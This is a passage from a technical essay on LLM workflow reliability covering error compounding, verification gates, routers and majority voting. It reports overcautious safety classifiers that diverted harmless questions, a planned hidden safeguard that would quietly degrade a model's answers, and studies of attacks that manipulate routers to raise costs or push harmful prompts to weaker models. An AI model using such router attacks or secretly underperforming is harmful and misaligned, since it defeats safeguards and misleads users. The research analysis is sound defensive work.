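The hard moves also differed from model to model, so a developer can't find them by studying the task alone. Average step accuracy can hide them too. If a chain has 99 perfect steps and one that fails half the time, the average is 99.5%, and improving any of the 99 gains nothing. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) similarly expect the reliability of a single long output to depend on a few key decisions. They draw on evidence from other studies and haven't fitted their model to data.

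### Errors that cause more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether step accuracy stays constant, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words. Each turn gives the model one word, and it has to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all of the models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning first, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on.

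The growing context explained part of this. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they also got worse as the errors increased. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since another mistake is a likely continuation of a history full of mistakes.

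Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in this experiment. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Among reasoning models, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432, while the largest models without reasoning managed no more than six. All of these models are more than a year old.

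Later work suggests that reasoning only partly solves this problem. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight kinds of task, with failed attempts at the same problem in the context. The models' new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the failed ones, even when the prompt labelled those as incorrect. Frontier models were less affected than small open-weight ones. These results may differ from those of Sinha and colleagues because their history contained only totals, whereas a failed attempt contains a whole line of reasoning for the model to follow.

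A step's score on clean inputs also does not reliably predict how well it handles earlier errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared accuracy on the same spatial problems with and without two wrong answers earlier in the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do well on the same problems in both conditions (a rank correlation of 0.73), but for GPT-4.1 the correlation was only 0.13. Developers therefore need to test each step with the kinds of wrong input that the previous step produces, as well as with correct inputs.

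Prompt chains have an advantage here because each call receives only what the code passes on. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy held up for longer when they kept only the most recent turns in the context. That worked because the latest total contained everything the model needed. The retailer's system can similarly pass on the extracted details without the extraction call's reasoning. A retry can undo this advantage if the code puts the rejected draft back into the context.

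*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) warns against deleting the record of an error once the error has had consequences. If the retailer has already paid a mistaken refund, removing the refund from the case file makes the text cleaner but leaves later steps with no record that the money has gone.

### MD5 in 196 dependent calls

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had a model compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 32-character fingerprint. Ordinary code did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and copy four numbers from each round to the next. Nearly any mistake changes the whole fingerprint, so the model is unlikely to get the right result by luck. With p = 0.99, the formula gives a 14% chance of success over 196 calls.

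OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got 21 of 34 completed fingerprints right, or 62%. If the errors were independent, that rate would require about 99.75% accuracy per step. The 62% excludes 71 sessions that never produced a fingerprint, some of which were aborted development runs. Counting them all as failures would lower the success rate to 20%, so the real rate is uncertain. Nearly half of the 71 ended within the first 24 calls, whereas a small constant error rate would have spread the failures over the whole run.

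The early collapses happened because the model writes its reasoning in a separate channel, and some services that run the model don't return this reasoning to it on the next turn. Without it, the model usually began to loop or stopped within 12 to 24 calls. Putting the same text into its ordinary messages didn't help. A short history helped in the running-total task, where the model needed only the last answer, but the MD5 model had to keep track of four numbers, their order and its place in the procedure.

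Seven long runs made the same mistake of jumping from round 39 to round 48, which none of the successful runs did. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) compares this with its own simpler task, in which the model wrote down a counter at every step and didn't lose count. In a prompt chain, a loop in the code keeps the count, so the model can't skip a round. Code can also carry values such as an order number directly to the steps that need them, which avoids the copying errors that caused many of the other failures.

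### Clean, contaminated and failed

Under the p^N formula, the first error ends the job, but a wrong value can sit in a case file for several steps before it does harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes this with three states. A run is clean if it contains no uncorrected error, contaminated if it contains one that someone could still correct, and failed if it can't be saved. The table gives the probability of moving from one state to another in a single step.

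| Current state | Clean next | Contaminated next | Failed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here q is the chance of a new error, r the chance of recovery, and b the chance that an existing error becomes irreversible. In the retailer's system, the quantity "2 kettles" contaminates the run, and the payment makes it fail. With no recovery (r = 0), the chance that a run is still clean after N steps is (1 − q)^N, which is the original formula.

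Wang and colleagues illustrate the model with q = 0.03 and b = 0.05. Without recovery, only 11% of runs avoid failure over 100 steps, and fewer than half of those end clean. If each contaminated run has a 25% chance of recovering at every step, 64% of runs avoid failure and 58% end clean. Without recovery, halving the rate of new errors would raise the share that avoids failure to only 31%. The parameters are made up, but the example shows how much a chain can gain from finding errors before they become irreversible.

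Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to find out where errors enter. In the larger of their two datasets, which supplied 88 of the runs, the error typically entered 18% of the way through the run and became visible much later. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the failures began with a wrong decision despite adequate information, and 26% with an invented fact or result. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Sometimes an agent mentioned the contradiction and carried on.

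Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. These results don't show how often agents recover, because the study included only failed runs, and a run that removed its error in time would probably have succeeded. A Claude model annotated the runs, and no human checked a sample of its work. The model placed the start of the error within one step of an existing human label in 59% of cases, though the human labels marked the decisive mistake, which can come later.

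The study also judged which checks could have exposed each error. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored could have exposed 74% of the errors, and a fixed statement of the task, written at the start, 67%. Checking beliefs against the actual environment, such as a database or web page, could have exposed 43%. Restoring a saved copy of the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Nobody reran the systems with these checks in place, so the percentages show how many errors each check could have exposed, not how many failures it would have prevented.

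### One wrong reference

A wrong name or number at the start of a chain can misdirect every later action. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) studied this in simulated office tasks. In one task, the agent looks up a customer account called Northwind Global, adds a note to it, changes its renewal date and emails its owner. The later instructions refer to the account only as "it" or "that account", and the database also contains a similarly named account, Northwind Labs.

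An agent can start with the right account and later switch to the wrong one, which Babu and Indukuri call binding drift. It can also pick the wrong account at the start and keep using it, which they call error propagation. Across eight models, drift occurred in 18% of the workflows that began correctly. In workflows with at least three actions, the share of actions taken on the wrong item rose from 3% for the first two actions to 28% for the third.

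One way to prevent drift is to store the first choice and make every later step use it. This lock eliminated drift, but when the researchers planted a wrong choice at the start, it tripled the number of wrong actions, from 907 to 2,746 over 1,280 runs, and no run succeeded. Some increase was inevitable, because the lock enforces whatever choice it stores. But Claude Opus 4.5 took 442 wrong actions with the lock and only 52 without it, so it had usually avoided the planted error when the lock was absent.

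A second call to a small, cheap model worked much better. Before each action, this model read only the original request and the list of possible items, and chose an item from scratch. Wrong actions fell to 189, which was 79% fewer than with no defence. But the share of workflows completed correctly also fell, from 29.2% to 25.2%, because the agents asked for clarification more often. The tasks were synthetic and deliberately confusing, so these rates don't predict how often office software would fail.

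In the retailer's system, the order number in the case file works like the lock. If a customer has bought kettles in two separate orders and the extraction step picks the wrong one, that order still passes the gate because it belongs to the sender. Every later step works from the wrong purchase. A separate call just before payment could catch this by identifying the order from the original e-mail, as long as it doesn't receive the first answer.

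### What a gate does to the arithmetic

Suppose each step is wrong 5% of the time. A gate after it rejects 80% of the wrong outputs, but also 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 first attempts:

```
                      pass      rejected
9,500 good outputs    9,025     475
  500 wrong outputs     100     400
total                 9,125     875
```

Of the outputs that pass, 100 in 9,125 are wrong, or about 1.1%. The system retries the rejected ones. If each retry has the same chances as the first attempt, the share of errors among passed outputs stays at about 1.1%, however many retries it takes. The probability that ten steps with such gates all succeed is (1 − 0.011)^10, or about 90%, compared with 60% without gates.

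In general, with a step error rate e, a share c of wrong outputs caught and a share f of good outputs rejected:

```
errors among passed outputs = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]
```

The catch rate has by far the larger effect on quality. The table keeps the 5% error rate and the 5% false rejections.

| Wrong outputs the gate catches | Errors among passed outputs | Ten steps all succeed |
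|---|---|---|
| No gate | 5.0% | 60% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 76% |
| 80% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 97% |

False rejections mostly add time and expense. Raising their rate from 5% to 20% increases the share of errors among passed outputs only from 1.1% to 1.3%, but each step needs 1.3 attempts on average instead of 1.1. Without retries, the original gates would stop 60% of e-mails at one of the ten steps and send them to a person.

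If the gate is itself a model call, ten steps take about 22 calls instead of ten. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) considers using fewer calls by checking several steps at once and sending the whole group back if the check rejects it. If the check is perfect and takes one call, as each step does, and 5% of steps have errors, checking after every step takes 2.1 calls per step, while checking after every fourth takes about 1.5. Much longer groups take more calls per step again, because they often contain an error and the system has to repeat them. A payment can't be part of such a group because the system can't take it back.

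Checking early matters when later steps build on the result. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) added three gates that checked numbers to a four-stage chain. The first gate detected 75.4% of the errors, and the other two raised the total only to 76.9%. With the gates, 16.2% of the errors survived to the end, compared with 60.7% without any check. A single check at the end left 58.4%, because no later step could act on what it found. The retailer's final check is more useful because it can stop the payment.

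Finding an error doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed, either. In the same experiment, the system corrected only 54% of the errors, partly because models didn't always follow the gate's feedback. The authors suggest giving the model the correct value directly.

An evaluator that requests revisions can make a chain less reliable. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) points out that such a loop helps only if it fixes more wrong outputs than it spoils good ones. For example, a step might be right 95% of the time, with an evaluator that rejects a fifth of the good drafts. If half of those needless revisions introduce an error, the evaluator spoils 9.5% of all drafts. Even if it fixed every real error, step accuracy would fall to 90.5%, and a chain of ten such steps would succeed 37% of the time instead of 60%.

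### When the gate has the same blind spot

The 90% figure assumes that errors at different steps are independent, that each retry has the same 5% risk of error regardless of earlier attempts, and that the gate is equally likely to catch any error. Hard cases break the second assumption. Suppose the model always misreads the same 5% of e-mails and reads the rest correctly. Each attempt at one of these e-mails has a 20% chance of getting past the gate, so if the system retries until something passes, every misreading eventually gets through. The error rate is then 5%, the same as without the gate, which has only added retries.

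A limit on retries prevents this. If the system e-mails a person after one rejection, about 1.1% of the outputs that pass are wrong. If it allows three attempts, about 2.5% are wrong. More retries save staff time on good outputs that the gate rejected by mistake, but they give a persistent error more chances to pass.

The assumption about the gate fails when the gate tends to miss the same errors that the step tends to make, which is likely when one model does both jobs. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites a test in which 14 open models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. A gate that catches only 35.5% of errors would bring the ten-step chain to about 70%, well short of 90%.

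Adding more gates of the same kind helps less than the arithmetic suggests. If the 20% of errors that pass the first gate are always the same ones, a second identical gate catches none of them. About 1% of passed outputs are still wrong, whereas a second gate with independent errors would reduce this to about 0.2%. Han's model covers the cases in between. It gives each wrong answer its own probability α of fooling a gate, and asks how likely an answer is to be right once k gates have accepted it:

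```
P(right, given k acceptances) = p₀ / [p₀ + (1 − p₀) × average of α^k]
```

Here p₀ is the share of right answers before any check, and the formula assumes that gates never reject a right answer. If α is the same for every error, each gate removes the same fraction of the errors that remain. If α varies, the first gate removes mostly the errors that are easy to detect, leaving later gates with errors that a similar check has already missed. In Han's example, half of the answers are initially wrong, a gate accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3. After five gates, 4.7% of accepted answers in the model are wrong, while a calculation that assumes independence predicts 0.2%.

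Adding gates cannot bring the error rate to zero if some errors pass every gate. Extra gates can even lower accuracy if they consistently reject good but unusual answers, because convincing mistakes then make up a growing share of the answers that pass.

Han recommends making the gate differ from the step it checks by using another model family, other evidence or a tool-based check. The gate's input can matter as much as the model that runs it. The retailer's policy check, for example, missed the second kettle because it never received the e-mail.

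A developer can measure the overlap by collecting the step's real errors and running the gate on each one twice. If the two results nearly always agree, the gate is missing the same errors every time, and running it again won't help. Invented errors aren't a good substitute, because a gate may catch those and still miss the ones its own model makes.

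## What happens when a router chooses the wrong path?

A customer e-mails a retailer to say that a new kettle gives off sparks and to ask for a refund. The router labels the e-mail "fault" instead of "refund", so it goes to technical support. That branch finds the right manual and sends a clear, polite reply about drying the base. Every step after the router works well, but the customer gets no refund and is told how to keep using a dangerous kettle.

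More gates in that branch wouldn't have helped, because they would check whether the reply was good technical support. Retries wouldn't have helped either. If the router is right 97% of the time and the branches are right 90% of the time, the system handles about 87% of e-mails correctly, and even perfect branches couldn't raise that above 97%.

A request sent down the wrong path also gets the wrong tools. Technical support can't pay refunds, so the sparking kettle cost the retailer no money. But suppose another customer asks how long a refund for order 4417 would take if the kettle turned out to be too small, and the router outputs "refund". The question enters the only branch with access to payments. It contains an order number, an item and something like a complaint, and the order belongs to the sender. The later steps may therefore work correctly and still process a refund claim that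 the customer didn't make.

One remedy is to let each branch reject misrouted inputs. The extraction prompt can allow the output "no refund requested", and code then sends the e-mail to a person. Sending it back to the router is less useful because it will probably get the same label again. The retailer should also count each kind of routing error separately. A single accuracy figure gives equal weight to a question sent to the refund branch and a fault report sent to the question branch, although only the first error can lead to a payment.

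### How routers decide

The simplest router is a rule in code, such as one that sends every message from the warehouse's address to the same branch. Rules are cheap and predictable, but they fail on cases the developer didn't foresee. The retailer's router is a model call, which handles unusual wording better but costs more and is itself vulnerable to injected instructions.

Trained classifiers are a third option. These are usually small models that learn from examples and output a score. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, describe four from an open-source project called RouteLLM. They choose between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one, and they learned from people's votes on pairs of model answers. One compares a new query with past queries, and another matches numerical profiles of queries and models. The other two are language models with extra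 training, one of which rates each query's difficulty from 1 to 5. In each case, code compares the score with a threshold:

```
if score(query) >= threshold:
    strong_model(query)
else:
    weak_model(query)
```

The developer sets the threshold so that a chosen share of typical queries, perhaps half, goes to the strong model. That share holds only while the queries stay typical. When Shafran and colleagues set the threshold using general chat questions, the routers sent about 98% of exam questions and school maths problems to the strong model. The bill can therefore multiply when customers start asking different kinds of questions, even if the code stays the same.

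A cascade postpones the decision until there is an answer to judge. FrugalGPT, a system from 2023, sends each query to the cheapest model first and moves up the price list until a classifier accepts the answer. Suppose a cheap call costs 1 cent, a strong call costs 10, and 30% of queries need the strong model:

```
router:   0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 cents per query
cascade:    1     + 0.3 × 10 = 4.0 cents per query
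```

The cascade costs slightly more than the router, and hard queries have to wait for two calls. But its classifier evaluates an actual answer, while the router's decision is based only on the question. Excluding the classifier's cost, this cascade is cheaper than always using the strong model if it escalates fewer than 90% of queries.

The classifier in a cascade can accept a fluent but wrong answer from the cheap model, which ends the cascade before the query reaches a stronger model. The cheap model shouldn't have tools with lasting effects, such as those that make payments.

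### When a cost router receives harmful requests

Developers use these methods to reach the right specialist, save money or prevent harm. What counts as a "wrong path" depends on the aim, so a router that works well for one aim can do badly on another. The retailer's router is wrong when the branch doesn't fit the job. A cost router is wrong when it sends a query to a stronger, more expensive model than it needs, or sends a hard query to a weak model. A safety router is wrong when it lets a dangerous request through or diverts a harmless one.

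*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested three of the RouteLLM routers on tasks so simple that the weak model did as well as the strong one. A good cost router would send nearly all of these tasks to the weak model. Instead, the routers sent at least 92% of the simple programming tasks and 98% of the simplest maths problems to GPT-4o, the strong model. They seemed to react to the subject rather than the difficulty. Adding words typical of maths or programming changed the route of most requests about other subjects.

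On simple code, this only wastes money. The same study also tested the routers on 50 harmful prompts. Two routers sent only 4% and 8% of them to GPT-4o, and the third sent 48%, about what random choice would. The rest went to Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023 that complied with all of them. GPT-4o refused every prompt in its plain form, although it complied with 60% after persuasive rewording.

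The training data may explain these choices. Of 48 harmful prompts that went to the weak model, 45 closely resembled examples in that data. Someone could plant such examples on purpose, which Kassem and colleagues see as a possible backdoor, but an ordinary imbalance in the data would have the same effect. Of two commercial routers from Amazon, one sent 69% of the harmful prompts to its stronger model, Llama 3 70B, and the other sent 10% to its stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 10% figure matters less if the cheaper Claude model also refuses such prompts.

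*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm this can do, using 250 harmful prompts. Most included a jailbreak, wording meant to get a model past its safety training. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts, and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, to 76%. The researchers then set four cost routers to divide the prompts about evenly between the two models. Between 40% and 45% of the answers were harmful, about four times the share with GPT-4o alone, even though nobody had attacked the routers. A developer who wants to save money this way needs a safety check before the cost router, or a cheap model that is safe enough for anything the router might send it.

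### When dangerous requests are rare

A separate safety router has a different problem, which is that nearly everything it screens is harmless. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 requests are dangerous. The router catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

```
                    diverted    let through
  100 dangerous         95             5
9,900 harmless         495         9,405
total                  590         9,410
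```

Only 95 of the 590 diverted requests, or 16%, are dangerous. The router is still useful, because about 1 in 1,900 of the requests it lets through is dangerous, compared with 1 in 100 of all requests. At the retailer, a dangerous request might be a fraudulent claim, and staff would have to read 590 e-mails to find the 95 fraudulent ones. At five minutes each, that would take 49 hours, including 41 spent reading e-mails from honest customers.

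In general, if π is the share of dangerous requests, r the share of them that the router catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags:

```
dangerous share of diverted requests = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]
```

Raising r from 95% to 99% increases the result only from 16% to 17%, while lowering f from 5% to 1% increases it to 49%. For rare dangers, most of the improvement has to come from fewer false alarms.

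In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a router had the error rates in the example, only about one in 530 flagged messages would be a real case. For half of the flagged messages to be real cases, the router could flag at most about one in 10,500 harmless messages.

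How cautious a router should be also depends on the damage each mistake does. Suppose a request has probability p of being dangerous, a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F. Diverting the request is the better choice when the expected cost of letting it through is higher:

```
p × M > (1 − p) × F,    or    p > F / (F + M)
```

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the router should divert any request with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. Many harmless requests will then take the wrong path, even if the router estimates every probability correctly. The developer can make these false alarms less harmful, for instance by sending flagged requests to another capable model instead of refusing them.

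All of this assumes that people don't adapt to the router, but someone who wants a dangerous answer can reword the request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Manipulated routers

Shafran and colleagues published a study of deliberate attacks on routers in January 2025. The attacker is a user, or anyone else who controls part of the text that reaches the router, and wants queries to go to the strong model, perhaps to run up a company's bill or to get expensive answers from a service that charges for cheap ones. Telling the router that a question was hard did not work well. The successful attacks used text crafted to raise the classifier's score, so they worked without the router following any instruction.

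When the attacker had full knowledge of the router, the attack moved between 73% and 100% of the affected queries from the weak model to the strong one, depending on the router and the type of question. The extra text rarely harmed the answers, because it disrupted the language models less than the routers. Attacks developed on one router also worked on others, though less reliably, moving between 16% and 82% of the queries on multiple-choice questions.

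The attack worked to different degrees on three commercial routers tested in late 2024. On Unify, it moved 79% to 91% of the queries that would have gone to the weak model to the strong one, and raised costs by a factor of about 1.7. On NotDiamond, it moved only 15% to 21% in the main test, though that router already sent most queries to the strong model. On OpenRouter, 9 of the 40 attack texts sent every query to GPT-4o and raised the cost more than eightfold, while the other 31 had no effect.

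In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues showed that attacks on routers can affect quality and safety as well as costs. The table shows the results for an attacker who could read the router's scores but not its internal workings. The first two rows are for school maths problems and the third is for the 250 harmful prompts.

| Attacker's aim | Who attacks | Forced route | Success on the four routers |
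|---|---|---|---|
| Higher costs | Someone who alters users' queries on the way | Weak to strong model | 86–99% |
| Worse answers | Someone who alters users' queries on the way | Strong to weak model | 10–95% |
| Harmful answers | The user | Strong to weak model | 9–92% |

Pushing queries toward the weak model was generally harder, perhaps because strange extra text makes a query look more complex. Some attacks instead sent more queries to the strong model. But on the most vulnerable router, the attack raised the share of harmful answers from 42.8% to 73.4%. Zhang and colleagues also cite a news report that a short, ordinary phrase before a harmful request was enough to make GPT-5's router send it to a faster, less secure model.

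Defences have to be cheap, because a check that costs as much as the strong model cancels the savings from routing. Shafran and colleagues tried a filter that flags unnatural text. It caught 97% of attacks on one router and wrongly flagged 3% of normal queries. But when the researchers changed an attack text to look more natural, the filter caught none of the altered queries. They also suggest watching for users whose queries reach the strong model unusually often, but an attacker can keep opening new accounts.

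RerouteGuard, the detector that Zhang and colleagues built, runs before the router and takes about nine milliseconds per query. It detected nearly all of the known attacks, but when attackers knew its internal workings and adapted to them, 26% to 32% of their attacks succeeded. A majority vote among the four routers did not help, since the same text worked against most of them.

The detector rarely flags normal queries by mistake, at under 2.5% on average, but the test sets contained as many attacks as normal queries. If only 1% of queries were attacks, a detector with a 2.5% false-alarm rate would block about 250 harmless queries for every 100 attacks. The detector also wrongly flagged about 4% of genuinely hard questions, which most need the strong model.

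Both studies used models from 2023 and 2024, mainly GPT-4o, an early GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, so their success rates don't apply to the routers AI companies run today. The studies still show that a system's router can be fragile even when its models are robust.

### ChatGPT's router for sensitive conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic both route messages for safety in their chat products, but in nearly opposite ways. To avoid bad answers to people in distress, OpenAI's router chooses a model that handles such conversations more carefully. Anthropic sends flagged requests to a less capable model to avoid giving expert help with weapons and cyberattacks.

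On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said reasoning models had followed its safety guidelines more consistently in tests and better resisted manipulation.

Later that month, users noticed that the router reacted to much more than acute distress. One user's investigation, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, reported that ChatGPT was silently sending messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT quietly switches to a stricter language model*, harmless personal messages often triggered the switch, as did questions about the model's persona. Critics found the switching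 patronising and objected that OpenAI didn't make clear when or why it happened.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded in a statement that Willison reproduced on his blog. Turley confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router for "sensitive and emotional topics" and compared it to how ChatGPT already routed questions that need more thought. The router worked message by message, any switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. This only partly answers the critics, because a user who doesn't suspect a switch has no reason to ask.

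By October, OpenAI had switched to sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model. OpenAI (2025) said this model would give helpful answers more quickly. The company also reported that 65% to 80% fewer responses fell short of its guidelines on mental health topics. That figure is for the updated model's answers, so it doesn't measure how often the router diverted a harmless message or missed a serious one.

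### Claude Fable 5's fallback to a weaker model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. If a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, which is called a fallback, and the user received a notice. Anthropic made the classifiers overcautious so that it could release the model sooner, and argued that an answer from Opus was far better than a refusal.

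Across users in every field, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, but most requests about biology and chemistry triggered one. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in the first days, even the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback.

Anthropic planned another safeguard, at first hidden from users, that would reduce the quality of Fable's answers when a request seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". The researcher Nathan Lambert argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is "categorically misaligned". Other critics feared the measure would prevent academics from testing the model or doing AI research in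 the public interest.

Anthropic explains in the model's *System Card* (2026) that it is concerned Claude could help other developers build equally risky systems without matching safeguards, though it is unsure how severe that risk is. Its terms already ban using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worries about most are also the most willing to break those terms. By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced the hidden measure with a visible fallback to Opus that served the same aim.

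The critics had a good argument, and it applies to routing in general. If a switch is visible, a developer can record it, notice false alarms and send the request elsewhere, but if the system silently weakens an answer, the developer can't tell a routing mistake from an ordinary model error. However, a visible fallback also shows people who are trying to evade a classifier which of their attempts failed.

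Fable's classifiers seem difficult to evade. Anthropic says outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many requests, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government believed it knew of a bypass method. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

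On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier that had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork should now rarely trigger a fallback. If the new classifier still catches every dangerous request that the old one caught, about 85% or more of the earlier fallbacks in those tests were unnecessary. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but the 85% figure doesn't show whether it misses more of them than the old one did.

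Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, now to Claude Opus 5, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional biology research. A better classifier may not solve this, because a vaccine developer and someone building a weapon can ask the same question. Anthropic addresses this by giving vetted researchers less restricted access, so the route depends on who is asking as well as on the text.

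### Fallbacks inside a workflow

Fallbacks are harder to handle when code, rather than a person, receives the answer. By default, developers who call Fable directly through Anthropic's API get no automatic fallback. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that a blocked call returns the usual success code along with a field that marks a refusal. Code that checks only for technical errors would treat an empty or unfinished output as a normal answer.

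Developers can turn the fallback on, but they have to do it for every call. Bricken and colleagues warn that retry buttons and the code that continues after a tool call often build their own requests and leave the setting out. Sending the blocked request to Fable again produces another refusal. Bricken and colleagues also recommend recording which model answered, because logs that record the requested model will be wrong after a fallback.

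Each call also falls back separately. Suppose the retailer runs its three parallel checks on Fable, and a customer writes that the new kettle smells of solvent and asks which chemical it might be. The fraud check and the tone check both receive the e-mail, so the chemistry question could trigger the classifier in either. With the fallback on, Opus might run one check and Fable the other two, a combination the developer may never have tested. With the fallback off, one check might return no verdict. The retailer's aggregator would then stop the payment, but an aggregator designed to pay unless a check flags a problem would send the money.

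## When do parallel calls correct errors, and when do they share them?

Running the retailer's three payment checks in parallel saves time, but it doesn't necessarily catch more mistakes. If several calls answer the same question, a majority vote can correct an error. In sectioning, each call handles a different part of the task, so there is no second answer to compare it with.

### When every part has to be right

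If a job has n parts, and each is wrong with probability p independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is:

```
failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

The arithmetic is the same as for a chain, so with p = 5%, a job with five parts fails 23% of the time. Error correlation, the degree to which calls are wrong on the same inputs, lowers this to as little as 5%.

The formula leaves out errors that no single part contains. *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which parallel agents repaired neighbouring modules of a program. With Claude Haiku 4.5, two modules sometimes both applied the customer's coupon. Each passed its test if the other did not apply the coupon, but together they failed. Claude Sonnet 5 made the same kind of mistake with web text, converting special characters twice. Such conflicts occurred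 in 9 of 18 runs with Haiku and 2 of 6 with Sonnet. Merging every change solved none of these 11 runs, and in one the program alternated between having both fixes and having neither. Two rules that verified changes before merging them solved all 11.

An aggregator can detect a contradiction only if it compares the parts. The retailer paid for the second kettle because no check compared the decision with the e-mail. A model can compare the parts, though not reliably. In *PARSER* (2026), a lead agent sends questions to sub-agents that search a long document in parallel. In one case, the sub-agents disagreed about which French airman a question meant, and the lead agent asked follow-up questions until the evidence favoured one airman. In another, it accepted a short, direct answer although a second sub-agent had found evidence against it.

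The aggregator also needs a rule for results that never arrive. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, it divided 22 commands among 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them. Only two had reported back by the deadline, so the agent never ran its planned final tests, and the program passed 92 of the 440 official tests. A model chose this division during the job, but a fixed workflow that waits for every call has the same weakness. The retailer's aggregator already stops the payment when a verdict is missing, so it only needs a limit on how long it waits.

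### How a vote corrects errors

Now suppose that five calls all judge whether a refund follows the policy. Each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if at least three calls are wrong, and there are ten ways to choose three calls out of five, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five:

```
3 wrong:   10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²  =  0.00810
4 wrong:    5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9   =  0.00045
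5 wrong:    1 × 0.1⁵         =  0.00001
total                           0.00856, or about 0.9%
```

For any odd number of votes N, with C(N, k) for the number of ways to choose k calls out of N:

```
P(majority wrong) = sum over k from (N + 1)/2 to N of
                    C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)
```

As N grows, this falls towards zero if p is below one half and rises towards one if p is above it. This result is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785.

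Summarizing votes before they reach the aggregator can also lose information. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers in three groups, each with a lead. If every lead passes on only its group's majority, four wrong votes can outweigh five right ones by forming a two-to-one majority in two of the groups. If each worker errs independently 10% of the time, the final verdict is wrong 0.23% of the time, compared with 0.09% for a direct vote of all nine. If the leads pass on vote counts instead, the verdict is the same as in the direct vote.

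### Votes that fail together

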